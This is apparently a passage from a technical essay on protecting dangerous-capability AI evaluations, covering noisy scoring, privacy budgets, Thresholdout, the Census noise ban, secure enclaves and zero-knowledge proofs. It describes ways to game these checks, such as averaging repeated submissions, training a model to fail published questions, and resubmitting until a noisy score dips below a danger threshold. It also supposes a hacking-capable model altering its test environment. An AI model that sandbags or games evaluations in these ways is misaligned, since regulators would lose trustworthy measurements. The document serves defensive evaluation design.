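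Formally, the server must satisfy this inequality for every submission, every set S of possible scores, and every pair of keys K and K′ that differ in one item:

> Pr[score is in S, using K] ≤ e^ε × Pr[score is in S, using K′]

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any score can be under one key than under the other. At ε = 0, the score wouldn't depend on the key at all, so it would be useless. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 10.5%, because e^0.1 is about 1.105.

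Ordinary rounding doesn't satisfy the inequality for any epsilon. When a score is at a rounding boundary, changing one item can raise the probability of displaying 50% from zero to one, which violates the inequality because any multiple of zero is still zero.

### Adding noise to a score

The standard way to satisfy it is the Laplace mechanism:

1. The server counts the right answers.
2. It draws a random number from a Laplace distribution, in which values near zero are the most likely and the probability falls off exponentially on both sides.
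3. It adds that number to the count and publishes the result.

Changing one item in the key changes the count by at most one, which shifts the probability curve sideways by at most one. The curve has the shape e^(−ε|x|), so this shift changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition of differential privacy requires.

The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε items. With ε = 0.1, that is 14.1 items, or 2.8 percentage points on a 500-item test. The sampling error for a model that gets half the items right is about 2.2 points. Combining the two (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives 3.6 points, which widens the 95% interval from about ±4.4 points to about ±7.1.

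Noise distorts sub-scores much more, because it doesn't shrink with the size of the group. If the test has ten subjects of 50 items each, one item affects only one subject, so the server can publish all ten sub-scores at a total epsilon of 0.1. But 14 items of noise is 28 percentage points on a 50-item subject, which makes the sub-score unusable.

### A budget that runs out

Each further score reveals a little more about the key, and the epsilons add up. An author can set a limit on the total in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop answering queries when developers reach it. By simple addition, 100 queries at an epsilon of 0.1 each use a total of 10.

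A four-option item shows what these totals mean. Suppose an attacker starts with no idea which option is right, and so gives each a 25% chance. After queries with a total epsilon of ε, the attacker's confidence in any one option can be at most e^ε / (e^ε + 3):

| Queries at 0.1 each | Total epsilon | Highest possible confidence in one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 10 | 1 | 48% |
| 30 | 3 | 87% |
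| 100 | 10 | 99.99% |

By the hundredth query, the guarantee gives no useful protection. The table also assumes that the attacker's doubts about this item are independent of the other items, so it doesn't cover the case where a very high total confirms nearly every answer despite the noise.

A more careful calculation gives a smaller total. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, quote a formula that allows a small probability, δ, of exceeding the strict limit. With δ set to one in a million, the total for 100 queries falls from 10 to about 6.3, which still permits 99% confidence. The formula helps more when there are many very noisy queries. For 10,000 queries at 0.01 each, it also gives about 6.3, compared with 100 by simple addition, but each score would carry 28 points of noise.

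The same budget limits overfitting. If the total epsilon is at most 0.1, a theorem in the same paper implies that a developer's chosen version has at most a 2% chance of scoring 10 or more points above its true ability on a 500-item test, however the developer used the earlier scores. But a total of 0.1 allows only one query with 2.8 points of noise. At a total of 1, which allows ten queries, the theorem permits a gap of 100 points and so guarantees nothing. On a 10,000-item test, a query with 2.8 points of noise uses an epsilon of only 0.005, so a total of 0.1 allows 20 queries.

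### Asking the same question again

If the server draws new noise every time, a developer can submit the same answers repeatedly and average the scores. The average of 100 scores has a tenth of the noise, or 0.28 points. A developer hill-climbing on the score can then detect improvements of about half a point, which the noise was meant to hide.

Individual answers are better protected. To test one answer, an attacker could make 50 submissions with it and 50 with nonsense in its place. A correct answer would raise the average score by one item, but the noise in the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 2.8 items. The attacker would judge the answer correctly about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A total epsilon of 10 guarantees much less protection than this because the guarantee has to cover every possible attack.

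The obvious fix is to give identical submissions identical noise, which the server can calculate from the submitted text and a secret number. Repeats then reveal nothing new, even from different accounts, and needn't count against the budget.

But a developer can easily make submissions with different text and the same true score. If the developer is sure that A is the right answer to a four-option item, it knows that B, C and D are all wrong. Answering five such items wrongly in every possible combination gives 3⁵, or 243, different submissions with the same true score, and each gets its own noise. This is even easier on a free-text test, where any nonsense counts as a wrong answer.

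Calculating the noise from the marks instead of the text would give all 243 submissions the same noise, but it would reveal as much about each answer as an exact score does. A developer could change one answer and see whether the displayed score changed. Barring a coincidence, it would change only when the mark for that answer did, and it would change every time. Diffix's noise, which depended partly on who matched a query, leaked information for a similar reason.

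So fixed noise stops the laziest attack, and the author still needs a budget that counts every distinct submission.

### A real rise shows through

How long it takes to see a change through noise depends on the size of the change. Suppose a developer scores two versions repeatedly, with new noise each time, until the difference between their averages is twice its standard error. On a 500-item test with an epsilon of 0.1 per query, this takes:

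| Difference between the versions | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| 1 item (0.2 points) | 3,200 |
| 5 items (1 point) | 128 |
| 25 items (5 points) | 6 |
| 75 items (15 points) | 2 |

Noise therefore hides single answers very well and small improvements fairly well, but it doesn't hide a large improvement. A developer whose new training method raises its model from 50% to 65% on a hacking test will see the gain with one query for each version. An epsilon small enough to hide that gain would also hide it from a regulator who sees the same score.

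Noise of this size also does little against the boosting attack. The attack relies on chance variation in random scores, which is about 11 items on a 500-item yes/no test. With 14 items of added noise, the attacker needs only roughly 2.6 times as many queries for the same gain.

### Thresholdout

With plain noise, every query uses up some of the budget, including the many that only confirm what the developer already knew. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that uses up the budget only when a query reveals overfitting. In their setting, an analyst can study a training set freely but can access a second, "holdout" set only through the algorithm. For a dangerous capability evaluation, a public practice set could serve as the training set and the reserved set as the holdout.

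The author chooses a tolerance, say 4 points, and a number of corrections the server will give. For each version of the model:

1. The server scores the version on both sets.
2. It compares the gap between the two scores with the tolerance plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, the server displays the practice score.
4. If the gap is larger, the server displays the reserved score with noise added, and uses up one correction.
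5. When no corrections are left, the server stops answering.

Here is an invented example that starts with five corrections:

| Version | Practice score | Reserved score | Gap allowed | What the developer sees | Corrections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 47% | 4.3 | 48% | 5 |
| 2 | 55% | 52% | 3.8 | 55% | 5 |
| 3 | 68% | 54% | 4.4 | 53.1% | 4 |

The developer could have calculated the first two displayed scores itself, so it learns from them only that the two sets roughly agree. It trained the third version on the practice items, and the server detected this. The noise in the allowed gap keeps the developer from finding the exact point at which the server's response changes.

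Because agreement reveals so little, the number of queries can in theory grow exponentially with the number of reserved items, n, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than n².

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with no real patterns. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random yes/no label, and put half the cases in the holdout. Their simulated analyst picked measurements that seemed to correlate with the label in both halves, then combined the best of them into a predictor. With 500 measurements, the predictor scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout, although the true accuracy of any predictor on random labels is 50%. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, with a tolerance of 4 points, the overfitting essentially disappeared. In another run, they gave 20 of the measurements a weak real connection with the label, and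 the analyst still found a good predictor.

Dangerous capability evaluations are much smaller than that, so chance produces larger differences between the two scores. With 10,000 cases in each half, the scores differ by about 0.7 points by chance, far below the tolerance of 4. With 500 cases in each half, they differ by about 3.2 points, so roughly one in five models that had not overfitted would still exceed the tolerance and use up a correction. Raising the tolerance to 10 points nearly eliminates these false alarms, but then the displayed score can be wrong by 10 points.

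The proof doesn't help at this size either. The theorem requires about 1.4 million reserved items for an author who wants 100 answers to be within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, and its guarantee lapses the first time the developer overfits. Dwork and colleagues say they didn't mean the settings in the proof for direct use, and their experiment used much less noise than the proof requires, so an author would be relying on that experiment rather than on the theorem.

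The practice set also has to be about as hard as the reserved set. If the author publishes only harmless, easier questions, every version will show a large gap and the corrections will soon run out. Thresholdout can work without a practice set, since it can check any estimate of the reserved score. The author could instead compare the reserved score with a prediction that allows for the difference in difficulty, but a reliable prediction would require results from many models.

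Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version that checks for error in only one direction. They meant it to catch a training score that is too high, but a regulator would mostly want to catch a practice score that is too low, which results when a developer trains a model to fail the published questions.

### The limit at about n² queries

A better algorithm probably wouldn't let developers query a small test indefinitely, because the limit that led Blum and Hardt to guarantee only the best score applies to every efficient algorithm. That limit is about n² adaptive queries for a test of n items. Dwork and colleagues credit the proofs to Hardt and Ullman and to Steinke and Ullman. For 500 items, n² is 250,000, but the theorem describes only how the limit grows, not its exact value.

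The proofs assume an adversary who knows the population the items come from. This is plausible, because a developer with a strong model may know very well what questions a virology test could contain and what the answers would be, but not which questions the author chose.

Thresholdout doesn't break this limit, because it stops once the developer has overfitted too often. Other algorithms can answer exponentially many queries accurately, but they would take far too long to run. In practice, a small test will use up its privacy budget long before it reaches the n² limit. The limit matters more for AI agents, which can submit versions around the clock, because the test's author can't rely on a better server algorithm to make unlimited queries safe.

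### Missing a danger threshold

In a contest, noise might put the sixth-best team in eighth place, and little follows from that. If a company or government will hold back any model that scores above 50%, noise can let a dangerous one through. With an epsilon of 0.1 on a 500-item test, the chance that the noisy score falls below 50% is:

| Exact score | Chance that the noisy score is below 50% |
|---|---|
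| 51% | 30% |
| 53% | 11% |
| 55% | 4% |
| 60% | 0.3% |

These figures are for a single query. Although the noise is meant to prevent overfitting, a developer who can submit repeatedly can use it to get a favourable result by chance. If a version scores exactly 53%, ten trivially different submissions, each with its own noise, would give the developer a 69% chance of getting at least one result under 50%.

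A safety margin reduces missed crossings but causes more false alarms. To have only a 1% chance of missing a model with an exact score of 50%, the regulator would have to act on any noisy score above 42.2%. A model with an exact score of 45% would then trigger a false alarm 88% of the time, and its developer could fairly complain that a random number had delayed its product.

As with the Ladder, it makes more sense to use noisy scores only as feedback during development and to base the release decision on the final version's exact score. These release decisions then need their own limit.

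Another algorithm from Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, suits such decisions and uses no noise. The developer asks yes/no questions about the reserved set, and the server limits the number of questions and the number of yes answers. Suppose "yes" means that a version scored below a danger threshold of 45%, and the server allows 100 questions but stops after the second yes. A version that would get 55% of all possible items right has about a 3.5 in a million chance of scoring below 45% on 500 items by luck.

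The developer can choose each version based on the earlier answers, but there are only 5,050 possible sequences of earlier answers (one before the first question, two before the second and so on, up to 100 before the hundredth). The chance that any version it submits passes by luck is therefore at most 5,050 × 3.5 in a million, or about 1.8%. Plain noise and Thresholdout can't offer a usable guarantee like this on a test of realistic size. However, the guarantee doesn't cover a model trained to fail questions on the subject, and the author has to write a new test after two passes.

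### The US Census and the ban on noise

The US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to the 2020 national census. Its officials argued that faster computers and easier access to voter lists and commercial data had made people easier to identify in supposedly anonymous tables, and the Bureau's own reconstruction of 2010 records supported this. Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that the Bureau added noise to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state totals that determine seats in Congress.

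After early tests, many people who rely on those figures feared that the data would be unusable, and Republican officials in Alabama sued to stop the system. The suit failed, and states drew their maps from the noisy data. But the complaints were partly justified, because noise that makes no difference to a state's figures can obscure a village's, just as it obscures a 50-item sub-score.

One reader of Dwork's blog post opposing the later ban pointed to Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish village in New York, where the 2020 figures show 17 Native American residents. That count may be real, a mistake on a form, or noise, and someone reading the table can't tell which. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who hosts the blog, conceded that differential privacy can produce absurd-looking results, such as negative populations, but he still thinks it balances privacy and accuracy about as well as any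 method could.

The Census Bureau planned to use noise again. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes how a working group compared ten methods, including rounding, suppression and three kinds of record swapping, and concluded that noise with a formal privacy guarantee was best for protecting the total population of each census block. One of the group's seven criteria was whether a method could track risk as it accumulates over time, which a privacy budget does but rounding doesn't.

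On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, overruled this. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bans "noise infusion" from everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. It makes coarsening, which includes rounding, grouping and using ranges, the preferred method, and suppression, or withholding figures, a last resort.

A department spokesperson told reporters that "indiscriminate" use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but gave no examples when asked. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, from August, gives much the same reason, that noise had led to concerns about accuracy and trust. It also acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of published data, especially for small areas and groups. Supporters have a reasonable argument about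 openness, since a reader can see that a figure is rounded or missing but can't see how far noise has moved it. (An agency can publish the typical size of its noise, which helps statisticians more than it helps residents of Kiryas Joel.)

Dwork and six co-signatories, including Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the 2020 system, reply that coarsening removes detail and can still expose individual figures when several coarsened totals are combined, as in their brewery example. They add that the ban covers the swapping the Bureau has applied to census records since 1990 and the noise it has used since 2002 in its Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a set of local employment statistics. According to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research*, the Bureau found in a simulation that it could release only 10% of the data in those indicators without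 noise.

The critics think the motive is political. They quote a think tank founded by the White House budget director, which objected that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from census data. The order doesn't mention citizenship.

The two sides disagree less about the trade-off itself than this suggests. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that removing a tool doesn't remove the trade-off it was used to manage. Bureau leaders said nearly the same at a statistics conference in August, where one said, "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable." Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, an account of that session, adds that the Bureau had long treated the choice of epsilon as technical when it was a policy decision about how much risk to accept. This seems right,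 and it applies to tests too. A statistician can calculate what an epsilon of 0.1 does to a score, but somebody accountable should decide how many missed crossings to accept for a given amount of secrecy.

Hart also reports that the Bureau counts swapping as noise but, oddly, makes an exception for probabilistic rounding, which it still allows outside the 2030 census with case-by-case approval. Under this method, a score of 47% might become 50% with a probability of 0.7 and 40% with a probability of 0.3. On a 500-item test, changing one answer would alter those probabilities by only 2 percentage points, so there would be none of the sharp boundaries that make ordinary rounding leak information. Probabilistic rounding is effectively random noise under another name, and an author whose readers distrust noise might find it easier to defend.

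The order's practical effects are only starting to appear. In August, the Bureau indefinitely delayed the one-year results of its American Community Survey, a large yearly household survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order. The results came out on October 29 instead of the usual early September. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of the tables with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that any data was missing.

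That is mildly reassuring, but those tables cover places with at least 65,000 residents (20,000 for some), where confidentiality is easiest to protect. The five-year results cover much smaller places, so they will be a harder test. On December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing them in January 2027. The first five-year results to comply fully with the order aren't due until 2029.

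## Sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs

Rounding scores and adding noise to them limits how much they reveal, but the evaluator and developer still have to decide whose machines will run the model. That choice determines whether the evaluator has to reveal the questions or the developer has to reveal the weights (the model's trained parameters).

The evaluator usually takes the risk. According to a Google DeepMind announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), contracts and promises not to log prompts have long kept outsiders' questions confidential. But a promise can still be broken by accident, and many researchers test models without one. *TRUCE* cites an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks by testing OpenAI's models under terms that didn't exclude training on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy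 is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

### Five ways to bring a test and a model together

*TRUCE* compares five arrangements and times three of them. The figures below are for Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,153 items that ask for the last word of a passage:

| Arrangement | Whom the parties have to trust | Time per item | Data moved for the whole test |
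|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the model | The developer, with the questions | Not timed | Not measured |
| The test author runs the model | The author, with the weights | Not timed | Not measured |
| A third party runs it | The third party, with both | 0.0530 seconds | 26 GB |
| An enclave runs it | The makers and operators of the hardware | 0.0535 seconds | 26 GB |
| Secure multi-party computation | Nobody with the data, if both follow the protocol | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 GB |

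In secure multi-party computation, the two sides split their secret numbers into random-looking shares and calculate on those. A weight of 12 might become 57 and −45, and neither share alone reveals the 12. This avoids trusting any hardware, but the whole test would take 17.6 hours instead of under five minutes, and each item would move about 39 GB between the two sides. *TRUCE* calls this overhead tractable, which seems optimistic for current models because they may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Both sides also have to know the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret.

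The enclave added only about 1% to the running time. It added about 18% on a much smaller language model, but small models are practical without an enclave.

### How an enclave works

An enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment. Its operator cannot read its contents, but outsiders can verify its code. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip at the factory, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature. The chip creates a separate key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. This key encrypts everything in memory, so a cloud company that removed the memory and read it would find only scrambled data.

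Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use this:

1. One party starts the enclave in a data centre with software that both have agreed on. That party can switch it off, but gets no other special power.
2. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, and signs a report that lists the hashes.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expected. It also supplies a random number that the signed report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
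4. Each party uploads its material over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends the questions and the testing code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model, sends the agreed output to the agreed recipient and shuts down.

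The hashes in the third step are useful only to someone who knows which software produces them. The source code should therefore be public, and building it should always produce an identical file. A single honest outsider can then expose a substitution by building the software and getting a different hash.

The code review is harder, because the code that runs a commercial model contains trade secrets. The evaluator still has to know what the program does, since a program that both parties approve could copy the questions to the developer. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of the code, provided that a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers but not opening a network connection. The evaluator can redact its own code in the same way. Both can write their programs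 against mock versions of the material they aren't allowed to see.

### From a rehearsal to a real model

The UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried an earlier form of this in 2024 with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose PySyft software manages the uploads and approvals. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the government's secret questions. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes, of which only 71 seconds were spent moving the files, running the model and returning the result.

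Neither side had anything to lose in that trial, and neither could have hidden everything from the other. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), Anthropic could read the institute's testing code, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such evaluations with real secrets on both sides. It supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from the previous year. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with prompts from the reserved set of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, which no model had processed before. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own unreleased prompts, designed to draw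 out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's replies. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that only AVERI decrypted and marked the replies in its test.

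The joint technical report by Trask and colleagues contains no scores, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how safe the model is. The pilot is evidence only that two organisations can complete the procedure. The prompts also tested whether the model would give harmful replies, not how much it could help a capable attacker.

The report puts the enclave's slowdown at under 5%. The figure comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which made the graphics chip, but *TRUCE*'s measurements suggest it is about right for a large model. The main burden was the time lawyers spent negotiating agreements and engineers spent reviewing code. The report doesn't say how many hours this took.

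Model size is another obstacle. The pilot used one graphics chip with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for the weights alone. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warns that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal proprietary details of the model, even if the messages are encrypted. Trask and colleagues name clusters as their next step.

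### What the evaluators still had to trust

In principle, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's protection. In the pilot, though, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model under test.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the model relied on proprietary Google code that would have taken too much engineering work to replace, so AVERI could neither inspect all of that code nor restrict it to the list of harmless functions. AVERI knew this and went ahead. They also acknowledge that outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys, and that Google's own service signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

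The paper's claim of "cryptographic guarantees" is therefore too strong for this pilot. AVERI had to trust that Google had neither written code to leak the questions nor certified a false report. Still, an ordinary test requires much more trust. When an evaluator sends questions through a developer's normal service, they arrive in readable form, and one careless engineer could add them to a training set. In the pilot, a leak would probably have required deliberate deception.

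Running the enclave on another company's cloud would have helped AVERI, but Google would then have had to trust a competitor's data centre with its weights.

Users also have to trust Intel or AMD, because the lowest layers of software on their chips are closed. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud company to target one customer by tampering with them. But attackers have found weaknesses in earlier enclaves, including side channels, which reveal secrets through indirect signs such as timing. If a chip's secrets leaked, or a manufacturer mishandled the keys behind its certificates, a signed report would no longer prove anything. Collusion might also be easier than it sounds, because Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American. A foreign government with a secret weapons test would have to consider whether US authorities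 could order all three to cooperate.

### Fixing the test in advance

A sealed test is hard to criticise, because a developer whose model fails it can't check whether the questions made sense. The test's author could also show a reviewer a good test and then use a bad one.

*TRUCE* proposes to prevent this with commitments. To commit to the question about the baker's flat dough, its author could join the question and its answer to a long random string, hash the result and publish the hash. The author can later reveal all three, but can't change any of them in the meantime, because that would change the hash. The random string stays secret until the author reveals it, so nobody can check guesses against the hash before then, as they could if the answer were hashed alone.

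The author commits to every item separately, then opens only the items an auditor picks at random. If fewer than 95% of the items in a test are sound, the chance that 100 randomly picked items are all sound is at most 0.6% (0.95 to the power of 100). A smaller sample is enough to catch a test with many broken items. If 27% of items are broken, OpenAI's lower estimate for SWE-bench Pro, ten random items have a 96% chance of including at least one broken item, although the auditor still has to recognise it.

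When the evaluation runs, the enclave can check that the items it receives match the published commitments, so the developer knows that its model faced the test the auditor sampled. However, the auditor reads the opened items, and opening 100 items from a 500-item weapons test reveals a fifth of it. The test's author would need to already trust the auditor with hazardous material.

### Proving a score without showing the model

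A developer can commit to a model in the same way, by publishing a hash of its weights. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can then show that the model with that hash earned a particular score on a particular set of items.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, set out the procedure:

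1. Software converts the model's calculation into a long list of small equations, for example that a certain weight times a certain input equals a certain intermediate value.
2. The developer runs the model on an item and produces a proof that some set of weights with the published hash satisfies every equation and gives the stated answer.
3. A further proof compares all the answers with the answer key and counts the matches, so the developer can publish the total and keep the answers private.
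4. Anyone can check the proofs without having the model.

Checking a proof is much faster than producing one because the software encodes the calculation as polynomials, which are formulas like 3x² + 2x + 5. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so if the developer has falsified even one step, a check at a random point will almost certainly fail.

After the test, a customer or regulator who doubts that the released model is the one that passed can ask the developer to prove that a particular reply came from weights with the same hash as the tested model. This would catch a developer that tested a safe model and sold a different one.

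Model size has been the main limit. The largest language model that South and colleagues report had 250,000 parameters, and proving a single step of its output took 46 minutes and required a 219 GB file, though checking the proof took under three seconds. Later systems are far faster, but their figures measure different things. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately so that many machines can share the work. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a model predicts a given text, which takes one pass through the model.

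| System | Size of model | Time to prove | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes | One step of output, measured |
| Wang | 124 million | About 14 minutes | One pass, projected from smaller measurements |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | Main operations only, 512 tokens |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Main operations only, 512 tokens |

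If each item on a 500-item test fitted into one pass of 512 tokens, the last figure would imply about 18 hours of proving, which is slow but feasible. However, a trillion-parameter model is more than 75 times the size of a 13-billion-parameter one, and models often write far more than 512 tokens on a hard question. A full proof for a leading model on a realistic dangerous capability evaluation is therefore not yet feasible, although given the progress since 2024, it is risky to assume that this will last.

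A faster proof would still expose the test questions to the developer. Wang states that NanoZK doesn't hide the prompt from the company running the model, and in zkLLMPoT the test items are public inputs to the proof. These systems keep the developer's weights secret and let the evaluator verify the score. Liang and colleagues limit the damage by having the developer commit to its weights before the auditor reveals the items. The developer then can't train on the items before this test, but it can before the next one, so the auditor needs new items every time.

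South and colleagues also describe proofs that keep the test items secret from the public. A developer could use these to show progress on an internal test without releasing it. But the developer would still have the items, and outsiders would learn little from a score on questions they know nothing about.

### Proving an answer instead

Proving that an answer is right takes much less work than proving that a model produced it. *P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a mathematical benchmark with public problems and private answers. A company runs its model on a problem and submits a zero-knowledge proof that the answer is correct, which anyone can verify without learning the answer.

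P4Bench uses two kinds of problem. Solving a satisfiability problem means finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, such as "A or B" and "not B or C". Solving a discrete logarithm problem means finding an unknown exponent. For example, if 3 raised to some power leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, an exponent of 3 works, because 3³ is 27, which is three sevens plus 6. With large numbers the search can become extremely hard, but checking a proposed answer stays easy.

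These problems suit the method because a short program can check any answer without an answer key. The proof only has to cover that program, which needs far fewer equations than a language model. Zhao and colleagues report that making and checking the proofs is practical, and that the benchmark distinguishes between leading models.

Few dangerous capability evaluations have this form. No set of equations determines whether cooler water will fix the baker's dough, and it is even harder to determine this way whether a laboratory protocol would work. Some hacking tasks come closer, since a program can check whether an input crashes a target.

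Even where the method fits, it would do little for a regulator, because it shares the main weaknesses of hashed answers. A proof doesn't show that the model found the answer, and a company that wanted a low score could submit fewer proofs. Developers can also still train on the public problems.

### Marking, outside tools and the score

Enclaves can handle free-text replies, but someone or something still has to mark them. AVERI's staff read the replies, which is slow. A second language model inside the enclave could mark them, but the hardware would certify only that this model ran, not that it marked correctly. If no one may read the replies, its mistakes could go unnoticed. If only the evaluator reads them, the developer can't dispute a mark or learn which dangerous reply it needs to prevent.

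Agent tasks are harder to run in an enclave because they often require communication with the outside, which the enclave restricts to protect its contents. An agent that searches the web for "dough not rising yeast 70 °C" reveals the question to the search company. The evaluator could put copies of the necessary tools inside the enclave, including target machines for a hacking test, but a model without live internet access might do worse than it would for a real attacker. Allowing only approved connections would help, though the evaluator would have to trust whoever was at the other end.

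Putting the answer key on the same machine as a model that is good at hacking is also dangerous, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave might help, because a model that altered its test environment would change the software's hash and stop the run. But in the procedure they describe, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, so catching a later change would require repeating the measurement during the run. Marking the answers in a separate enclave would be a simpler precaution.

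None of this works unless the developer agrees to take part. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment up to early 2025, the model's owner could refuse any request, and they suggest legislation for cases where an owner declines important research.

The enclave still has to release the score. A developer that receives exact totals for many versions of its model can optimise against them, just as it could with totals from an ordinary scoring server. To limit this, the approved code could round the score or add noise, and the evaluator could refuse further runs. But an enclave that erases everything when it shuts down can't count earlier queries, so someone has to keep that record elsewhere.

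The enclave also doesn't protect against a developer testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that scored lowest by luck. Its signed report would correctly confirm that score, and so would a zero-knowledge proof.

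## Who may see the test and what is published about the results

Enclaves are still new, and most test authors rely instead on rules about who may have the questions, what those people promise and what anyone may publish afterwards.

### Publishing everything, with rules attached

MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate grades, began with the most open arrangement, releasing all 43,090 prompts of a trial version (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*). The prompts tested how often models gave unsafe replies on subjects such as violent crime and weapons. MLCommons withheld the replies because some might contain information useful to criminals. It also kept specialist terms out of the prompts so that it could publish them, and accepted that this made the prompts less effective.

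Companies that published results for their models had to follow several rules:

- They must not train on the prompts, and must retract a result if they find that the prompts were in the training data.
- They should avoid techniques that raise the score without making the model safer, such as studying the list of hazards and tuning the model to refuse questions on just those topics.
- They must not change the weights, instructions or safety features of a system while advertising its result.
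- They must state which version of the test they used and label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete.

MLCommons said it could enforce these rules by restricting the use of its trademarks, correcting the record in public, or permanently banning a system, even for an accidental violation.

A ban matters only to a company that wants the endorsement. A malicious group with a downloaded model can use the prompts however it likes. Even if companies are honest, MLCommons would depend largely on them to search their own training data and report what they find. The second rule is also hard to apply, because teaching a model to refuse questions about weapons is ordinary safety work. The rule arguably forbids scoring 50 versions of a model and publishing the luckiest, but an outsider could not tell whether a company had done this.

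### Reserving or delaying questions

Vidgen and colleagues expected later versions to be less open. They were considering withholding a random portion of the prompts or certain types of prompt, or delaying publication by a set period such as six months.

Withholding a random portion of the prompts makes the public and private sets equally hard on average, so a gap between the two scores helps to detect overfitting. Withholding the most hazardous types of prompt protects people, but a gap is then much weaker evidence of overfitting, because the two sets may differ in difficulty.

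AILuminate has a public practice set and a private official set. Together they contain more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). With the practice set, developers can check that their software works, and critics can read thousands of examples, without seeing the official prompts.

Delayed release eventually gives critics the whole test. The First Proof mathematicians, for example, published their solutions after about a week. Delaying the release of a dangerous capability evaluation by six months would keep its questions out of training data for that long, but the author would then need a new test. If each test cost over $200,000, as WMDP did, two a year would cost more than $400,000.

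A delay suits questions about software flaws that engineers will soon fix, but it does little for questions about making a pathogen.

### Sharing under contract

An author can also give the questions only to people who have identified themselves and agreed to conditions. Li and colleagues restrict access in this way to the papers they collected for biology unlearning. Maple and colleagues mention another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, with controlled access to its data.

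A contract with a named developer can go further than MLCommons' public rules. It can list the engineers who may see the questions, require them to delete their copies, and limit how many versions of a model they score. The limit on versions matters most for preventing hill-climbing.

A breach may leave no evidence. The test's author can partly address this by sending each company a slightly different wording of every question. If a copy leaks, the author can tell from the wording which company received it. The author can also check whether a company's model does better on the wording that company received than on the wording sent to its rivals, which would suggest memorisation.

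### Giving the test to a third party

If the test's author and the developer don't trust each other, a third party can run the test. The author sends it the questions, the developer sends it the model, and it reports the score and then deletes the questions and the model. Both sides have to trust the third party, and a leading model may be hard to move because it is very large and runs on the developer's own custom systems.

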